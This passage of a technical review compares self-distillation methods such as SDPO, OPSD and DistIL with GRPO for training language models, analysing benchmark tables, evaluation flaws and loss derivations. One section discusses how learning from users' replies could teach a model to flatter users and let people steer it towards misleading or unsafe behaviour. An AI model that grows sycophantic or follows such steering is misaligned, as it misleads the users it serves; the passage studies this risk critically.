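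The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, is a partial exception. With a thinking teacher and thinking off at test time, it scored 19.5% when the teacher's prompt included the correct solution, 12.3% when it included no solution and 22.1% when it included another problem's solution. Including a solution helped even when it was for a different problem, perhaps by showing the teacher what a worked answer looks like.

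The teacher's thinking mode had a much larger effect. With thinking off at test time, students were more accurate if the teacher's had been switched on, by 7.6 points for the 1.7B model and by 17.3 to 28.9 points for the three larger ones. The students had learned to think in a mode meant for direct answers, which they could copy because it doesn't depend on anything hidden from them. Their responses became 2.7 to 5.8 times as long, and up to 70% contained a stray marker that closes a thinking block.

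Adhinarta and colleagues chose the best checkpoint for each type of test, which inflates every variant's scores, but they averaged over four seeds. They also cite three other studies from 2026 that reached the same conclusion about OPSD. The result applies to reference solutions in maths, and it doesn't show that error messages are equally useless to the teacher in programming tasks.

In the single-token test of Sabbaghi and colleagues, the teacher's preferred tokens spoiled answers about as often as they corrected them. This result is hard to interpret because a harmful token may be a bad choice, or it may start a good argument that only the informed teacher could finish. Letting the teacher complete the same responses would separate the two cases, since the teacher would also fail after a bad token but would succeed if the student just couldn't finish the argument.

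### Which feedback helps

The results above mostly concern complete solutions. Feedback on a particular attempt could avoid both problems, because it can give the teacher new information without replacing the student's own reasoning.

Hübotter and colleagues compared four kinds of feedback for SDPO on programming problems. The model solved 27.9% of them before training and without feedback.

| Feedback in the teacher's prompt | Teacher's accuracy before training | Teacher repeats the student's result | Student's accuracy after training | Student's entropy |
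|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test output, such as an error message | 32.5% | 13.7% | 39.9% | 0.40 |
| A correct attempt by the student | 42.4% | 12.1% | 42.6% | 0.41 |
| Both | 42.5% | 10.1% | 48.3% | 0.38 |
| Both, and the attempt under review | 39.3% | 30.0% | 44.5% | 0.23 |

Adding the test output to a correct attempt barely changed the teacher's accuracy, but the trained student gained 5.7 points. The teacher gap $\Delta$ is therefore a poor guide to which feedback to use. A plausible reason is that an error message helps the teacher find the mistake in the student's program, but the teacher doesn't need to find that mistake to write a correct program from scratch.

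The correct attempts in this experiment were also unusual as privileged information because the student had written them itself. It could already produce them some of the time, and they pass Robert and Qader's test better than a textbook solution does. However, the evaluation reused the training problems, with some extra tests, so memorised solutions may account for part of the gains.

Showing the teacher the attempt under review made results worse. The teacher got the same test output as the student 30% of the time, and the student's entropy fell sharply. The teacher apparently tended to copy the attempt, including its mistakes.

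Kara and Ersoy (2026) use this copying in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*. A larger model, QwQ-32B, compares the student's solution with a reference and writes a critique. The critique repeats the correct steps word for word and rewrites the wrong ones, staying close to the student's approach. With this critique in its prompt, the teacher gives token probabilities close to the student's up to the mistake and sharply different ones there. With a reference solution instead, the log-ratios in their examples were negative almost everywhere, even for an entirely correct answer, because the reference used different wording and a different method. A critique that only marked a step as correct, without repeating it, had a similar effect.

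They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 282 hard maths problems and tested it on 30 others, with 12 attempts at each.

| Training method | Average accuracy | Majority answer correct | At least one attempt correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 19.7% | 26.7% | 76.7% |
| Self-distillation with the reference solution | 30.6% | 43.3% | 86.7% |
| Self-distillation with the step-by-step critique | 35.8% | 56.7% | 90.0% |

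The critique's lead of 5.3 points over the reference solution amounts to fewer than two of the 30 problems, and Kara and Ersoy picked the best checkpoint separately for each measure. Both self-distillation runs used a teacher with thinking on and a student with thinking off. Given the OPSD ablation, this may explain much of their lead over GRPO, though it can't explain the difference between the two kinds of feedback. A critique of a different attempt would have been a useful control. The critic is also a much larger model that was given the reference solution, so some of the help comes from outside the student.

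Hints about intermediate steps look promising too. Robert and Qader summarise a comparison by Yu and colleagues in which a stronger model taught a weaker one. On C-Eval, an exam benchmark, the student scored 63.0 when the teacher had no privileged information, 59.5 when it had the final answer, and 71.3 when it had step-by-step hints that left the calculations undone. Since the teacher was a stronger model, this ranking may not hold for self-distillation.

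Wu and colleagues compared two kinds of information given to the teacher when training search agents, using a method where the reward sets the direction of each update and the teacher adjusts only the size. Telling the teacher which answer had been wrong gave 12.4% accuracy, slightly below GRPO's 12.8%. Giving it pieces of evidence gave 14.0%, and giving it both gave 14.5%. The wrong answer mostly affected the score of the last step, while the evidence helped the teacher judge the earlier searches.

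## Training runs compared with direct reward maximisation

Whether distillation outperforms direct reward maximisation in practice depends on how often real teachers give bad advice, which no proof can determine. Several groups have trained the same models with both methods. SDPO did better than GRPO in the first comparisons and worse in some later ones, largely because the groups measured different things.

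### What a fair comparison has to fix

Both methods should get the same training problems, the same information about them, and the same budget. Measuring that budget in hours instead of attempts can change the result. Each attempt takes slightly more compute under SDPO because the teacher also has to process it, but SDPO-trained models soon write much shorter answers. SDPO can therefore get through more attempts per hour, and may look better when the budget is measured in hours.

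The comparison also depends on when training stops. A method that improves quickly and then levels off will win if training ends early. Some researchers report results for the last checkpoint (a saved copy of the model), while others report the best one in the run. Reporting the best checkpoint favours methods whose accuracy peaks and then falls. Finding that peak requires measuring the reward during training, so a learner that never observes the reward can't stop there.

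A fair comparison requires tuning each method's settings separately, with similar effort. Hübotter and colleagues searched for good settings for both methods, and their GRPO baseline includes several recent improvements.

Finally, the test problems should be new, since a student may have memorised the solutions in its teacher's prompt.

### Code

Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the 131 contest-style programming problems in LiveCodeBench v6. They used a random half of each problem's tests to produce feedback, then scored the model on the same problems with all the tests. After 80 steps, or about 20,000 attempts, its accuracy had risen from 27.9% to 48.8% with SDPO and to 41.2% with GRPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter of the attempts.

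To find the source of SDPO's advantage, they also averaged its log-ratios over each response, so that every token in a response got the same weight, as in GRPO. SDPO still did better than GRPO, and separate weights for each token improved it further. Its lead was small with the smallest Qwen3 models and larger with the bigger ones, but it did worse than GRPO with the older Qwen2.5-1.5B. They conclude that the method needs a model that is already good at using feedback in its prompt.

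To check how much of this was memorising, Adhinarta and colleagues split the problems into halves and trained on only one. They ran both methods for 200 steps with four random seeds.

| Model | Method | Training problems, step 80 | New problems, step 80 | New problems, change by step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | SDPO | 48.6% | 30.1% | −2.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 43.8% | 33.3% | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | SDPO | 49.2% | 33.9% | −0.5 |
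| Qwen3-14B | GRPO | 45.4% | 36.4% | +4.9 |
| OLMo-3-7B | SDPO | 52.9% | 25.2% | −9.9 |
| OLMo-3-7B | GRPO | 39.7% | 32.7% | +2.6 |

SDPO leads on the training problems at step 80 (first column), as in the original experiment, but GRPO leads on new problems for all three models (second column). By step 200, none of the SDPO-trained models is better at new problems than it was before training.

The stopping point also affected the original result. On the training problems, GRPO overtook SDPO after about 160 steps for both Qwen3 models. It finished at 50.9% to SDPO's 48.9% on the smaller model and 54.1% to 51.9% on the larger. SDPO stayed ahead for OLMo. The claim that SDPO needs only a quarter of the attempts is therefore based on a comparison with a GRPO run that was still improving when it ended.

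The students seem to have memorised solutions to problems rather than tricks for passing particular tests. When Adhinarta and colleagues scored solutions to the training problems on tests not used in training, SDPO kept 76% to 91% of its gain. The original evaluation added new tests but no new problems, so it couldn't detect this memorising. Adhinarta and colleagues also sampled eight programs per training problem from Qwen3-14B models trained with SDPO and GRPO, and counted the structurally distinct ones. The SDPO-trained model wrote fewer, as one would expect if it were reproducing a memorised solution.

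The re-test covers only about 65 problems (half of 131), so each problem is worth about 1.5 points, and SDPO's score losses on the two Qwen3 models amount to less than two problems each. Except for OLMo, the evidence that SDPO failed to help on new problems is much stronger than the evidence that it did harm.

Having so few training problems also makes them easy to memorise. If each step uses 32 problems, as in the SDPO settings that Agrawal and colleagues list, 80 steps go through the half-sized training set about 39 times, compared with about 20 times in the original experiment. SDPO might do better with thousands of problems, but GRPO still improved on new problems with the same small training set.

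DistIL's coding result probably has the same weakness as SDPO's. Agrawal and colleagues used SDPO's code and its split between training tests and evaluation tests. They mention a separate set of test questions for science but none for coding. At step 80, DistIL solved 48.2% of the problems, SDPO 46.7% and GRPO 40.5%, so DistIL led SDPO by about two problems out of 131.

GRPO's deficit also depends on how one measures it. At a low sampling temperature, which makes the models' choices more predictable, GRPO passed 60.0% of individual tests and SDPO passed 64.3%. At a higher temperature, GRPO passed 63.9% and SDPO's score was unchanged. There is also some doubt about which loss the DistIL run minimised. DistIL's main feature is forward cross-entropy, but the table of settings lists reverse KL as its coding loss, which may be an entry left over from SDPO's table.

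### Science questions and tool use

The science questions come from SciKnowEval, a multiple-choice benchmark, and cover chemistry, physics, biology and materials science. For tool use, the model has to turn a user's request into the correct software call. The checker returns only right or wrong, so SDPO gives its teacher a correct attempt from the same group. Hübotter and colleagues and Agrawal and colleagues both tested on new science questions, so these comparisons are more informative than the coding ones.

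The table gives the best accuracy reached within five hours of training, averaged over 16 samples per question. The GRPO column reports the standard version, which makes four updates per batch of attempts.

| Model and task | GRPO | SDPO (Hübotter and colleagues) | SDPO (Agrawal and colleagues) | DistIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, chemistry | 74.5 | 80.9 | 80.2 | 80.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, physics | 72.7 | 75.6 | 72.4 | 80.8 |
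| Qwen3-8B, biology | 59.9 | 56.8 | 63.6 | 66.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, materials | 77.1 | 78.4 | 75.9 | 76.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use | 67.7 | 68.5 | – | – |
| OLMo-3-7B, chemistry | 56.7 | 80.0 | 79.2 | 81.0 |
| OLMo-3-7B, physics | 63.3 | 66.1 | 64.9 | 74.5 |
| OLMo-3-7B, biology | 55.8 | 52.8 | 52.9 | 55.3 |
| OLMo-3-7B, materials | 75.0 | 79.1 | 78.1 | 76.9 |
| OLMo-3-7B, tool use | 65.0 | 62.1 | – | – |

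In Hübotter and colleagues' runs, SDPO beat GRPO in seven of ten cases, with an average accuracy of about 70% against 67%. OLMo's chemistry result accounts for roughly 70% of the difference in averages. In that case, SDPO took 50 minutes to match the accuracy GRPO reached after five hours.

After one hour, SDPO averaged 64%, standard GRPO 56%, and a version of GRPO with one update per batch, as in SDPO, 60%. Comparing SDPO only with standard GRPO therefore overstates its speed. The one-update version hardly improved after the first hour. SDPO led the better GRPO version at each point by three or four percentage points, both after one hour and after five.

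DistIL beat SDPO in seven of eight cases, with its largest gains in physics, but the comparison isn't even. All the GRPO figures in Agrawal and colleagues are identical to those in Hübotter and colleagues, so they were apparently copied from the earlier paper. That paper's runs used a different type of GPU, which matters when the budget is measured in hours. DistIL's learning rate was also five times SDPO's, while the baselines kept their published settings.

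The two SDPO columns show how much results vary between papers. With Qwen3-8B on biology, SDPO scored 56.8% in one paper and 63.6% in the other, which is a larger gap than most of those between methods.

Two more papers trained Qwen3-8B on the same science questions. *I-SDPO* proposes combining SDPO and GRPO and reports how much the combination improves on each, so the scores of SDPO and GRPO can be calculated. The table shows averages over the four science domains.

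| Source | GRPO | SDPO | SDPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hübotter and colleagues | 71.1 | 72.9 | 1.9 |
| Agrawal and colleagues | 71.1 | 73.0 | 1.9 |
| *I-SDPO* | 56.7 | 65.7 | 9.1 |
| Adhinarta and colleagues | 67.1 | 69.2 | 2.1 |

SDPO beats GRPO in all four rows, though the first two use the same GRPO figures. The much larger lead in *I-SDPO* (2026) comes mainly from a low GRPO score, which suggests a weaker baseline or a shorter run.

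Adhinarta and colleagues also tested each model on the domains it hadn't been trained on. Their figures are for the model after 200 steps, not the best checkpoint. The last two columns give the average change on the other four domains, in points.

| Trained on | SDPO, same domain | GRPO, same domain | SDPO, other domains | GRPO, other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 52.5% | 51.0% | −12.8 | +1.2 |
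| Chemistry | 77.7% | 68.9% | −16.6 | +1.6 |
| Materials | 73.5% | 76.2% | −7.1 | +1.2 |
| Physics | 73.1% | 72.4% | −12.5 | +0.9 |
| Tool use | 53.5% | 66.3% | +0.9 | −2.1 |
| Average | 66.1% | 67.0% | −9.6 | +0.6 |

Within the training domain, the two methods did about equally well on average, though SDPO was clearly better in chemistry and GRPO in tool use. SDPO improved faster at first in biology, chemistry and physics. But outside the training domain, every SDPO model trained on science got much worse, while the GRPO models improved slightly.

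The tool-use row shows the effect of the stopping rule. The model scored 57.9% before training, so 200 steps of SDPO lowered its score on the task it was trained on. Hübotter and colleagues reported 68.5% for the same task, but that was the best score in the run. Someone who can measure accuracy can stop early and keep the better model.

Accuracy on some other tasks fell drastically. After SDPO training on physics, accuracy on tool use fell to 12.5%, with a standard deviation of 16.6 points across seeds. Some runs evidently lost the skill almost completely, while others kept much of it. One plausible cause is that training on these science questions rewards quick answers, since the model only has to choose among four options. A habit of answering immediately may not work on other tasks.

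Part of the difference could also come from the learning rates. SDPO's published learning rate for science is ten times that of standard GRPO. If the re-run used both defaults, the SDPO models may have moved further from the starting model because their steps were larger. Comparing the models at equal distance from the starting model would separate this effect from the effect of the loss.

In an earlier test, by contrast, SDPO caused slightly less forgetting than GRPO. Hübotter and colleagues measured their coding models' general abilities, such as following instructions, creative writing and broad knowledge. The average score fell from 43.5 to 42.4 after SDPO and to 41.8 after GRPO. Those runs were shorter, at 80 steps, and SDPO's learning rate was a tenth of the one used for science.

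*Denser ≠ Better* (2026) supports the less favourable result. It compares the methods when a model trains on several kinds of data in succession, and finds that SDPO's performance collapses when the data changes. Reordering the data only partly prevents this. In one set of runs on maths, GRPO scored 5 to 31 points higher than SDPO with a frozen teacher on all eight benchmark results. In another set, the differences ranged from 1 point in SDPO's favour to 7 in GRPO's. In that second set, SDPO did worse with a teacher that moved 5% towards the student at each step than with a frozen one, so a moving teacher may be one cause of SDPO's weaker performance.

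Rich feedback is well suited to longer tasks with many tool calls. *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026) has the model write hints about its own failed attempts and gives those hints to the teacher. With a 4-billion-parameter model, this method showed a small gain over GRPO on two simulated customer-service tasks. About a third of the hints were wrong or empty, which limits how good such a teacher can be.

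### Maths

Distillation has its clearest advantage over GRPO on problems that the model can't solve at all. Agrawal and colleagues trained two models on their 738 problems, each of which Qwen3-4B had failed in all 512 attempts, and gave the distillation methods worked solutions. The table averages results on three maths contests, AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025. "Any correct" is the share of problems with at least one correct answer among several.

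| Method | Qwen3-4B, accuracy | Qwen3-4B, any correct | Qwen3-8B, accuracy | Qwen3-8B, any correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.3 | 66.8 | 62.5 | 77.3 |
| GRPO | 47.3 | 66.8 | 62.5 | 77.3 |
| Fine-tuning on the solutions | 42.9 | 64.8 | 60.6 | 76.8 |
| SDPO | 47.8 | 70.1 | 63.6 | 81.6 |
| OPSD | 49.2 | 71.9 | 63.9 | 80.9 |
| DistIL | 51.2 | 73.9 | 64.6 | 82.4 |

GRPO had no signal here, but the distillation methods differed from it in both their objective and their access to the solutions. Access to the solutions isn't enough by itself, since fine-tuning on their text made both models worse. A fairer comparison of the objectives would give GRPO the solutions too, for example by starting some attempts partway through a solution.

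GRPO's scores also matched those of the untrained models to the first decimal place on every benchmark, which is surprising. A problem that a model fails 512 times may still have a success rate of one in 1,000. At that rate, the 16,000 or more attempts in the GRPO run should have included about 16 successes, each of which would have changed the model a little. The larger model's result is even harder to explain, because the problems were selected for being too hard for the smaller one.

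The comparison between SDPO and OPSD is cleaner, because in this experiment they differ only in the direction of KL. OPSD, which uses forward KL, was about 1.5 points more accurate on the smaller model and 0.3 points on the larger. DistIL was more accurate than OPSD by another 2.0 and 0.7 points. This order agrees with the theory of Agrawal and colleagues, but each contest has only about 30 problems and the results use each method's best checkpoint, so the small differences on the larger model are weak evidence.

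Distillation also raised the "any correct" figures more than the average accuracy. For SDPO on the larger model, "any correct" rose by 4.3 points and average accuracy by 1.1 points. In this experiment the students kept the variety that the coding students lost, perhaps because each maths problem appeared only a few times in training.

When the training problems are easier, GRPO gets a reward signal it can learn from, and distillation's advantage over it shrinks. Adhinarta and colleagues trained OPSD and fine-tuning for 200 steps and GRPO for 500, then tested all of them with thinking mode on. OPSD raised Qwen3-1.7B from 34.4% to 41.8%, while the better GRPO run reached 37.4%. For Qwen3-8B, OPSD's 65.0% was barely above GRPO's 64.3%. OPSD's result didn't depend on showing the teacher the correct solution, and applying the loss to only the last 10% of tokens produced a similar gain.

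*Rebellious Student* (2026) used SDPO for maths training on Qwen3-8B-Base, a model that had not been trained to follow instructions. Within 20 steps, the score fell to zero and the responses became extremely long. This fits the view that SDPO needs a model that can interpret its teacher prompt, but the paper attributes the failure to the suppression of words such as "wait", a known effect of SDPO.

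### Training on a single hard problem

Memorising is harmless when the aim is to solve one particular problem. Hübotter and colleagues trained on one of the hardest LiveCodeBench problems at a time until a program passed. GRPO can't help before the first success, so they compared SDPO with two methods that don't update the parameters: sampling independent attempts, and keeping the feedback from earlier attempts in the prompt.

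They selected problems that Qwen3-8B rarely solves and measured the chance of finding a solution within 2,750 attempts.

| Problems | Independent attempts | Feedback kept in the prompt | SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard (19 problems) | 72.3% | 68.4% | 78% |
| Very hard (9 problems) | 41.5% | 35.6% | 53.2% |

SDPO was also faster on the very hard problems, reaching a 22% chance of success in about a third of the attempts the other methods needed. It solved every problem they solved and one they didn't, which it first solved on attempt 321.

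Keeping feedback in the prompt worked worst, partly because after roughly 800 to 1,000 attempts the prompt had no room for the oldest messages, whereas SDPO stores what it learns in the parameters. The comparison counts attempts but not the computation used for updates, and it covers only nine problems. Still, it is the best evidence that error messages can lead a model to solutions it would otherwise rarely find, because here a remembered solution counts as a success rather than a flaw in the test.

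### Learning from users' replies

All of these experiments have a checker, but *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) applies SDPO to conversations, which have no recorded reward. The teacher's prompt contains the user's next message, introduced as a future message that should guide the answer. In one example, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet, the model replies "YES, water is wet," and the user writes "I said YES or NO only." This complaint lowers the teacher's probability for the extra words.

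The conversations came from WildFeedback, a collection of real chats filtered for signs of feedback such as complaints and requests for changes. About 14,000 of these conversations contained a reply from the user and produced around 50,000 training examples. The original answers came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the student models learned from corrections to other models' mistakes.

This makes the training off-policy, which can bias the gradient estimate. Kleine Buening and colleagues estimate the gradient at each position from a single token and call the estimate unbiased. That is true if the token is freshly sampled from the student, but a token written by GPT-4 biases the estimate because the average is then taken over GPT-4's distribution instead of the student's. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026), which uses this version of SDPO as a baseline, writes the loss as a full KL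 divergence at each position. Computing the loss in that form avoids the bias.

Kleine Buening and colleagues had no reward to measure, so they judged success by comparing scores on standard benchmarks before and after training. In AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, another language model compares the answers with those of a reference model. IFEval checks whether answers follow explicit instructions, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge.

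| Model | AlpacaEval | IFEval | Arena-Hard, maths and code | Arena-Hard, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| OLMo-3-7B, fine-tuned | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| OLMo-3-7B, preference-trained | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |
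| Qwen3-8B, unfiltered chats | 49.3 → 50.7 | 83.9 → 84.5 | 14.0 → 13.4 | 13.7 → 14.0 | 62.5 → 62.4 |

Most scores rose, usually by one or two points, and few fell. Even a random sample of chats, not filtered for feedback, produced small gains on the first two benchmarks. Copying the recorded answers can't explain these gains, because fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on those answers cut its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9.

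The experiment doesn't show whether distillation beats reward maximisation here, because it includes no model trained on an estimated reward. One could train a reward model on the same conversations and run GRPO against it. The benchmarks also measure quality only indirectly, through an AI judge's preferences or checks a program can run, and the people who wrote the complaints never saw the new answers.

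The paper's formal argument is weaker than its experiments. It assumes that users tend to choose replies with high reward, and that the model treats a reply $o$ as a Bayesian would, as evidence about which response came before it. The expected log-ratio for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{o}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x,o)}{\pi(y\mid x)}\Big] = r(x,y) - \log Z(x,y).$$

Kleine Buening and colleagues interpret this as maximising the user's hidden reward $r$, up to a normalising term $Z$. But $Z$ depends on the response, so it doesn't drop out of the gradient as a baseline would.

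An example that isn't in the paper shows why this matters. Suppose the model gives a good or a bad answer with equal probability. Users reply "thanks" to 90% of good answers and "that's wrong" to 90% of bad ones. After a reply of "that's wrong", Bayes' rule raises the probability of the bad answer from 0.5 to 0.9. Averaged over replies, both answers have the same log-ratio, $0.9\ln 1.8 + 0.1\ln 0.2 \approx 0.37$. This quantity measures how strongly an answer affects the user's reply, not whether the user liked the answer.

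The prompt asks for a better answer in light of the message, and real models, unlike this Bayesian reasoner, mostly treat a complaint as an instruction. This is why the method can work, but the evidence that it does is experimental.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also tested whether a model can adapt to one person, with language models simulating the users. One simulated user wanted short, casual answers suitable for beginners. After 50 interactions, a judge preferred the trained model to the original in over 85% of comparisons, and after 200, in over 95%. When the user's preference reversed after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted. In a longer test, Qwen3-8B learned three compatible preferences one after another and kept the earlier ones.

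A method that adapts a model to users so quickly could also teach it to flatter them. The study doesn't measure this directly. The closest evidence comes from a simulated user who disliked opening praise such as "Good question". The model learned to leave it out, so it would presumably give more praise to a user who enjoys it. The judge in these tests was told to consider only style and ignore factual accuracy, so its scores couldn't have shown whether the model became less truthful as it became more agreeable.

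Qwen3-8B scored 36.6% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, before training on the real conversations and 36.5% after. This is some evidence that the training did not harm its factual knowledge. But TruthfulQA consists of isolated questions, whereas flattery usually appears when a user has expressed an opinion or objected to a correct answer. To test for flattery directly, researchers could have users wrongly dispute correct answers during training, then check whether the model had become less willing to give those answers.

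Irrelevant messages seem to do little harm. When a user asked for an email and then wrote "What is 27*4?", the log-ratios were close to zero throughout the email. After a change of subject, they were sometimes slightly positive, as if the user had accepted the answer. Manipulation is a greater danger, because people could keep steering a model towards misleading or unsafe behaviour through their replies. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't by itself tell such replies from honest feedback. They suggest that the teacher's prompt could include principles for interpreting feedback, but report no test of this.

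## Using an observed reward together with the teacher

SDPO and OPSD leave the observed reward out of their losses even for tasks that have one. Including it adds evidence that the teacher can't supply about whether the student's own attempts succeed. One pass or fail result per attempt is enough for a policy gradient, and a small, noise-free policy-gradient step doesn't lower the expected reward. The difficulty is deciding what to do when the reward and the teacher's signal conflict.

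### Adding the reward to the loss

The obvious combination is a sum. Sabbaghi and colleagues analyse

$$J_{\text{mix}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{H}\,J(\pi) + \lambda\,J_{\text{FKL}}(\pi),$$

where $H$ is the response length, $J_{\text{FKL}}$ is minus the forward cross-entropy per token, and $\lambda$ is a fixed weight. For a small step of size $\eta$, the expected reward changes by

$$\eta\sum_t \mathbb{E}_{s_t\sim\pi}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[A^\pi(s_t,a)^2\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim q}\big[A^\pi(s_t,a)\big]\Big] + O(\eta^2).$$

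The squared term comes from the reward and can't be negative. For one prompt with pass-or-fail rewards, it adds up to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the student's success rate. The other term is the effect of copying the teacher $q$ and can have either sign.

In the earlier example with approaches L and R, the student succeeds 46% of the time, so the reward contributes +0.248 to the change in expected reward per unit of $\eta$, and the teacher contributes −0.24$\lambda$. The two almost cancel at $\lambda = 1$, and at $\lambda = 2$ the expected reward falls by 0.23 per unit of $\eta$.

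Sabbaghi and colleagues prove in Lemma 5.4 that no fixed $\lambda$ is safe for every task. The proof uses their task with a safe route and a difficult one. The student takes the difficult route with probability $\varepsilon$ and succeeds on it with probability $\varepsilon$, but succeeds on the safe route with probability $1-\varepsilon$. The teacher takes the difficult route with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and succeeds on either route with probability $1-\varepsilon$.

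| $\varepsilon$ | Student's success rate | Teacher's success rate | Effect of the reward term | Effect of the teacher term | The sum does harm if $\lambda$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 82.0% | 90.0% | +0.148 | −0.56$\lambda$ | 0.26 |
| 0.01 | 98.0% | 99.0% | +0.019 | −0.95$\lambda$ | 0.020 |
| 0.001 | 99.8% | 99.9% | +0.002 | −1.00$\lambda$ | 0.002 |

When the student nearly always succeeds, the rewards hardly vary and their gradient vanishes, but the pull towards the difficult route stays strong. The lemma doesn't rule out all sums, because on a task where the student sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, training on the sum still raises the reward if $\lambda$ is small enough. This is an argument for reducing the teacher's weight as training goes on. *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does so after a warm-up. It also distils only on above-average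 attempts, and reports better results than GRPO or self-distillation alone.

SDPO's developers tried a mixture of 90% GRPO advantages and 10% SDPO advantages on programming problems. The mixture clearly beat SDPO with the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, but did slightly worse with stronger models. They suggest that the pass-or-fail signal can harm a strong model. Because they tested on the training problems, the results may also reflect memorisation.

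Other groups have mostly used a sum as a baseline for more elaborate methods. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on questions about images. *Unifying Group-Relative and Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Sample Routing* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used the science and tool-use tasks from the SDPO experiments, while *Learning from Own Solutions* (Shan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) included programming. In *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the teacher was the student's starting model after GRPO training on maths.

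| Source | Task and student | GRPO | Distillation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Images, Qwen3-VL-8B | 53.9 | 52.5 | 52.9 |
| Li and colleagues | Science and tool use, Qwen3-8B | 74.0 | 71.1 | 72.3 |
| Shan and colleagues | Code, Qwen3-8B | 39.6 | 41.5 | 34.4 to 39.1 |
| Lin and colleagues | Maths, Qwen3-4B | – | 47.8 | 47.7 |
| Sabbaghi and colleagues | AIME 2024, Qwen3-1.7B, external teacher | 22.3 | 32.1 | 25.0 |

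The sum of the reward and distillation terms does not beat the better of the two alone in any row. The sum may be poorly tuned, since researchers have less reason to tune a baseline than their own method, but the same pattern across five groups is hard to dismiss. Yang and colleagues attribute it to a mismatch of scale, because rewards are bounded while a KL loss can be arbitrarily large.

### Reward for direction, teacher for size

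Yang and colleagues' own method, RLSD, has no distillation loss. It starts from the GRPO advantage $A$ of the whole attempt and adjusts it for each token:

$$\hat A_t = A\,\Big[(1-\lambda) + \lambda\,\mathrm{clip}(w_t,\,0.8,\,1.2)\Big], \qquad w_t = \left(\frac{q(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi(y_t\mid s_t)}\right)^{\mathrm{sign}(A)}.$$

A token in a successful attempt gets more credit if the hidden answer makes it more likely, and a token in a failed attempt gets more blame if the hidden answer makes it less likely. The weight is always positive, so the teacher can't turn blame into credit.

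In the failed program `range(1, n + 1)`, the plus sign has a probability of 0.90 under the student and 0.20 under the teacher. Its weight is 4.5, which the clipping reduces to 1.2. Since $\lambda$ starts at 0.5, the plus gets only 10% more blame than a neutral token. Over the first 50 of 200 steps $\lambda$ falls to zero, and the rest of the run is plain GRPO. (These numbers follow the paper's algorithm listing. Its final formula, read literally, wouldn't cap the blame in failed attempts.)

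RLSD averaged 56.2% on five image benchmarks, compared with 53.9% for GRPO, and finished second to SDPO on one of them. It needed only the final answers, whereas the OPSD baseline used full reasoning from a much larger model. The 2.3-point gain over GRPO is surprisingly large for adjustments of at most 10% in the first quarter of training. The results have no error bars, so some of the gain may be luck.

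The guarantee about direction holds for each sampled token but not for the average update. Suppose a student chooses equally often between method M, which succeeds 48% of the time, and method N, which succeeds 52% of the time. The teacher gives M a probability of 0.6. GRPO's average advantage, before normalisation, is −0.02 for M and +0.02 for N. With RLSD's initial weights, M's successes count more and its failures less, and the averages become +0.03 and −0.03. The student therefore moves towards the worse method. (This example isn't in the paper.) Clipping keeps such errors small, and they disappear once $\lambda$ reaches zero.

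SC-GRPO, the method of Shan and colleagues, avoids this problem because its weight doesn't depend on which token the student wrote:

$$f(D) = \frac{D}{D+c}, \qquad D = \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\big).$$

The teacher $q$ is the same model with one of its own correct attempts in the prompt, and $c$ is roughly the 75th percentile of $D$ in the batch. With the probabilities from the Python example and $c = 0.05$, the plus sign gets a weight of 0.96, the "1" after it gets 0.63, and every other token gets 0.04 or less. All possible tokens at a position have the same weight, so the better ones still get higher average updates.

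The method applies these weights when at least two attempts in a group succeed and at least one fails. If all fail, it gives a small bonus to those that differ most from a randomly chosen failed attempt.

SC-GRPO averaged 47.4% over five benchmarks in maths, code and multi-step tasks, compared with 39.4% for GRPO. On code, SC-GRPO scored 43.2% and GRPO 39.6%, but about half of that gain came from the bonus for being different. Without the bonus, SC-GRPO scored 41.4%, about the same as SDPO. The coding test again reused the training problems, although SC-GRPO still outperformed a stronger GRPO variant on new problems from Codeforces. Weighting every kind of group lowered accuracy to 36.6%, so the method depends on using the weights selectively.

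Lin and colleagues give the teacher more influence. Their method, OPDVR, uses the full log-ratio of teacher to student probability as the size of each update, but discards tokens where the sign of the log-ratio conflicts with the result. After a failure, it penalises only the tokens to which the teacher assigns a lower probability than the student does. In the 4B setting, about half the tokens conflicted. Discarding them raised average accuracy on maths from 47.8% to 49.1%, while keeping only the conflicting tokens lowered it to 44.6%.

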